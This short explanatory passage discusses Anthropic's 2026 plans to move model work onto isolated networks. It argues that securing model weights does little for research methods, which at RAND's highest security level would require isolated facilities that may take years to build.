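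Moving to isolated networks soon would be difficult. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted it could do so within one or two years, though it also thought powerful AI might arrive in that time. By October it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had given physical security controls a lower priority in this project.

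Isolating the machines that run a model protects the weights on them but does little for the methods, which researchers still discuss and edit on other machines. Protecting the methods at RAND's highest security level would require moving the research itself into isolated buildings, with vetted staff and separate suppliers for the most sensitive projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such facilities can take years to complete. If AI could automate much of the research by early 2027, a developer that finished securing its weights before starting to protect its methods would probably be too late.
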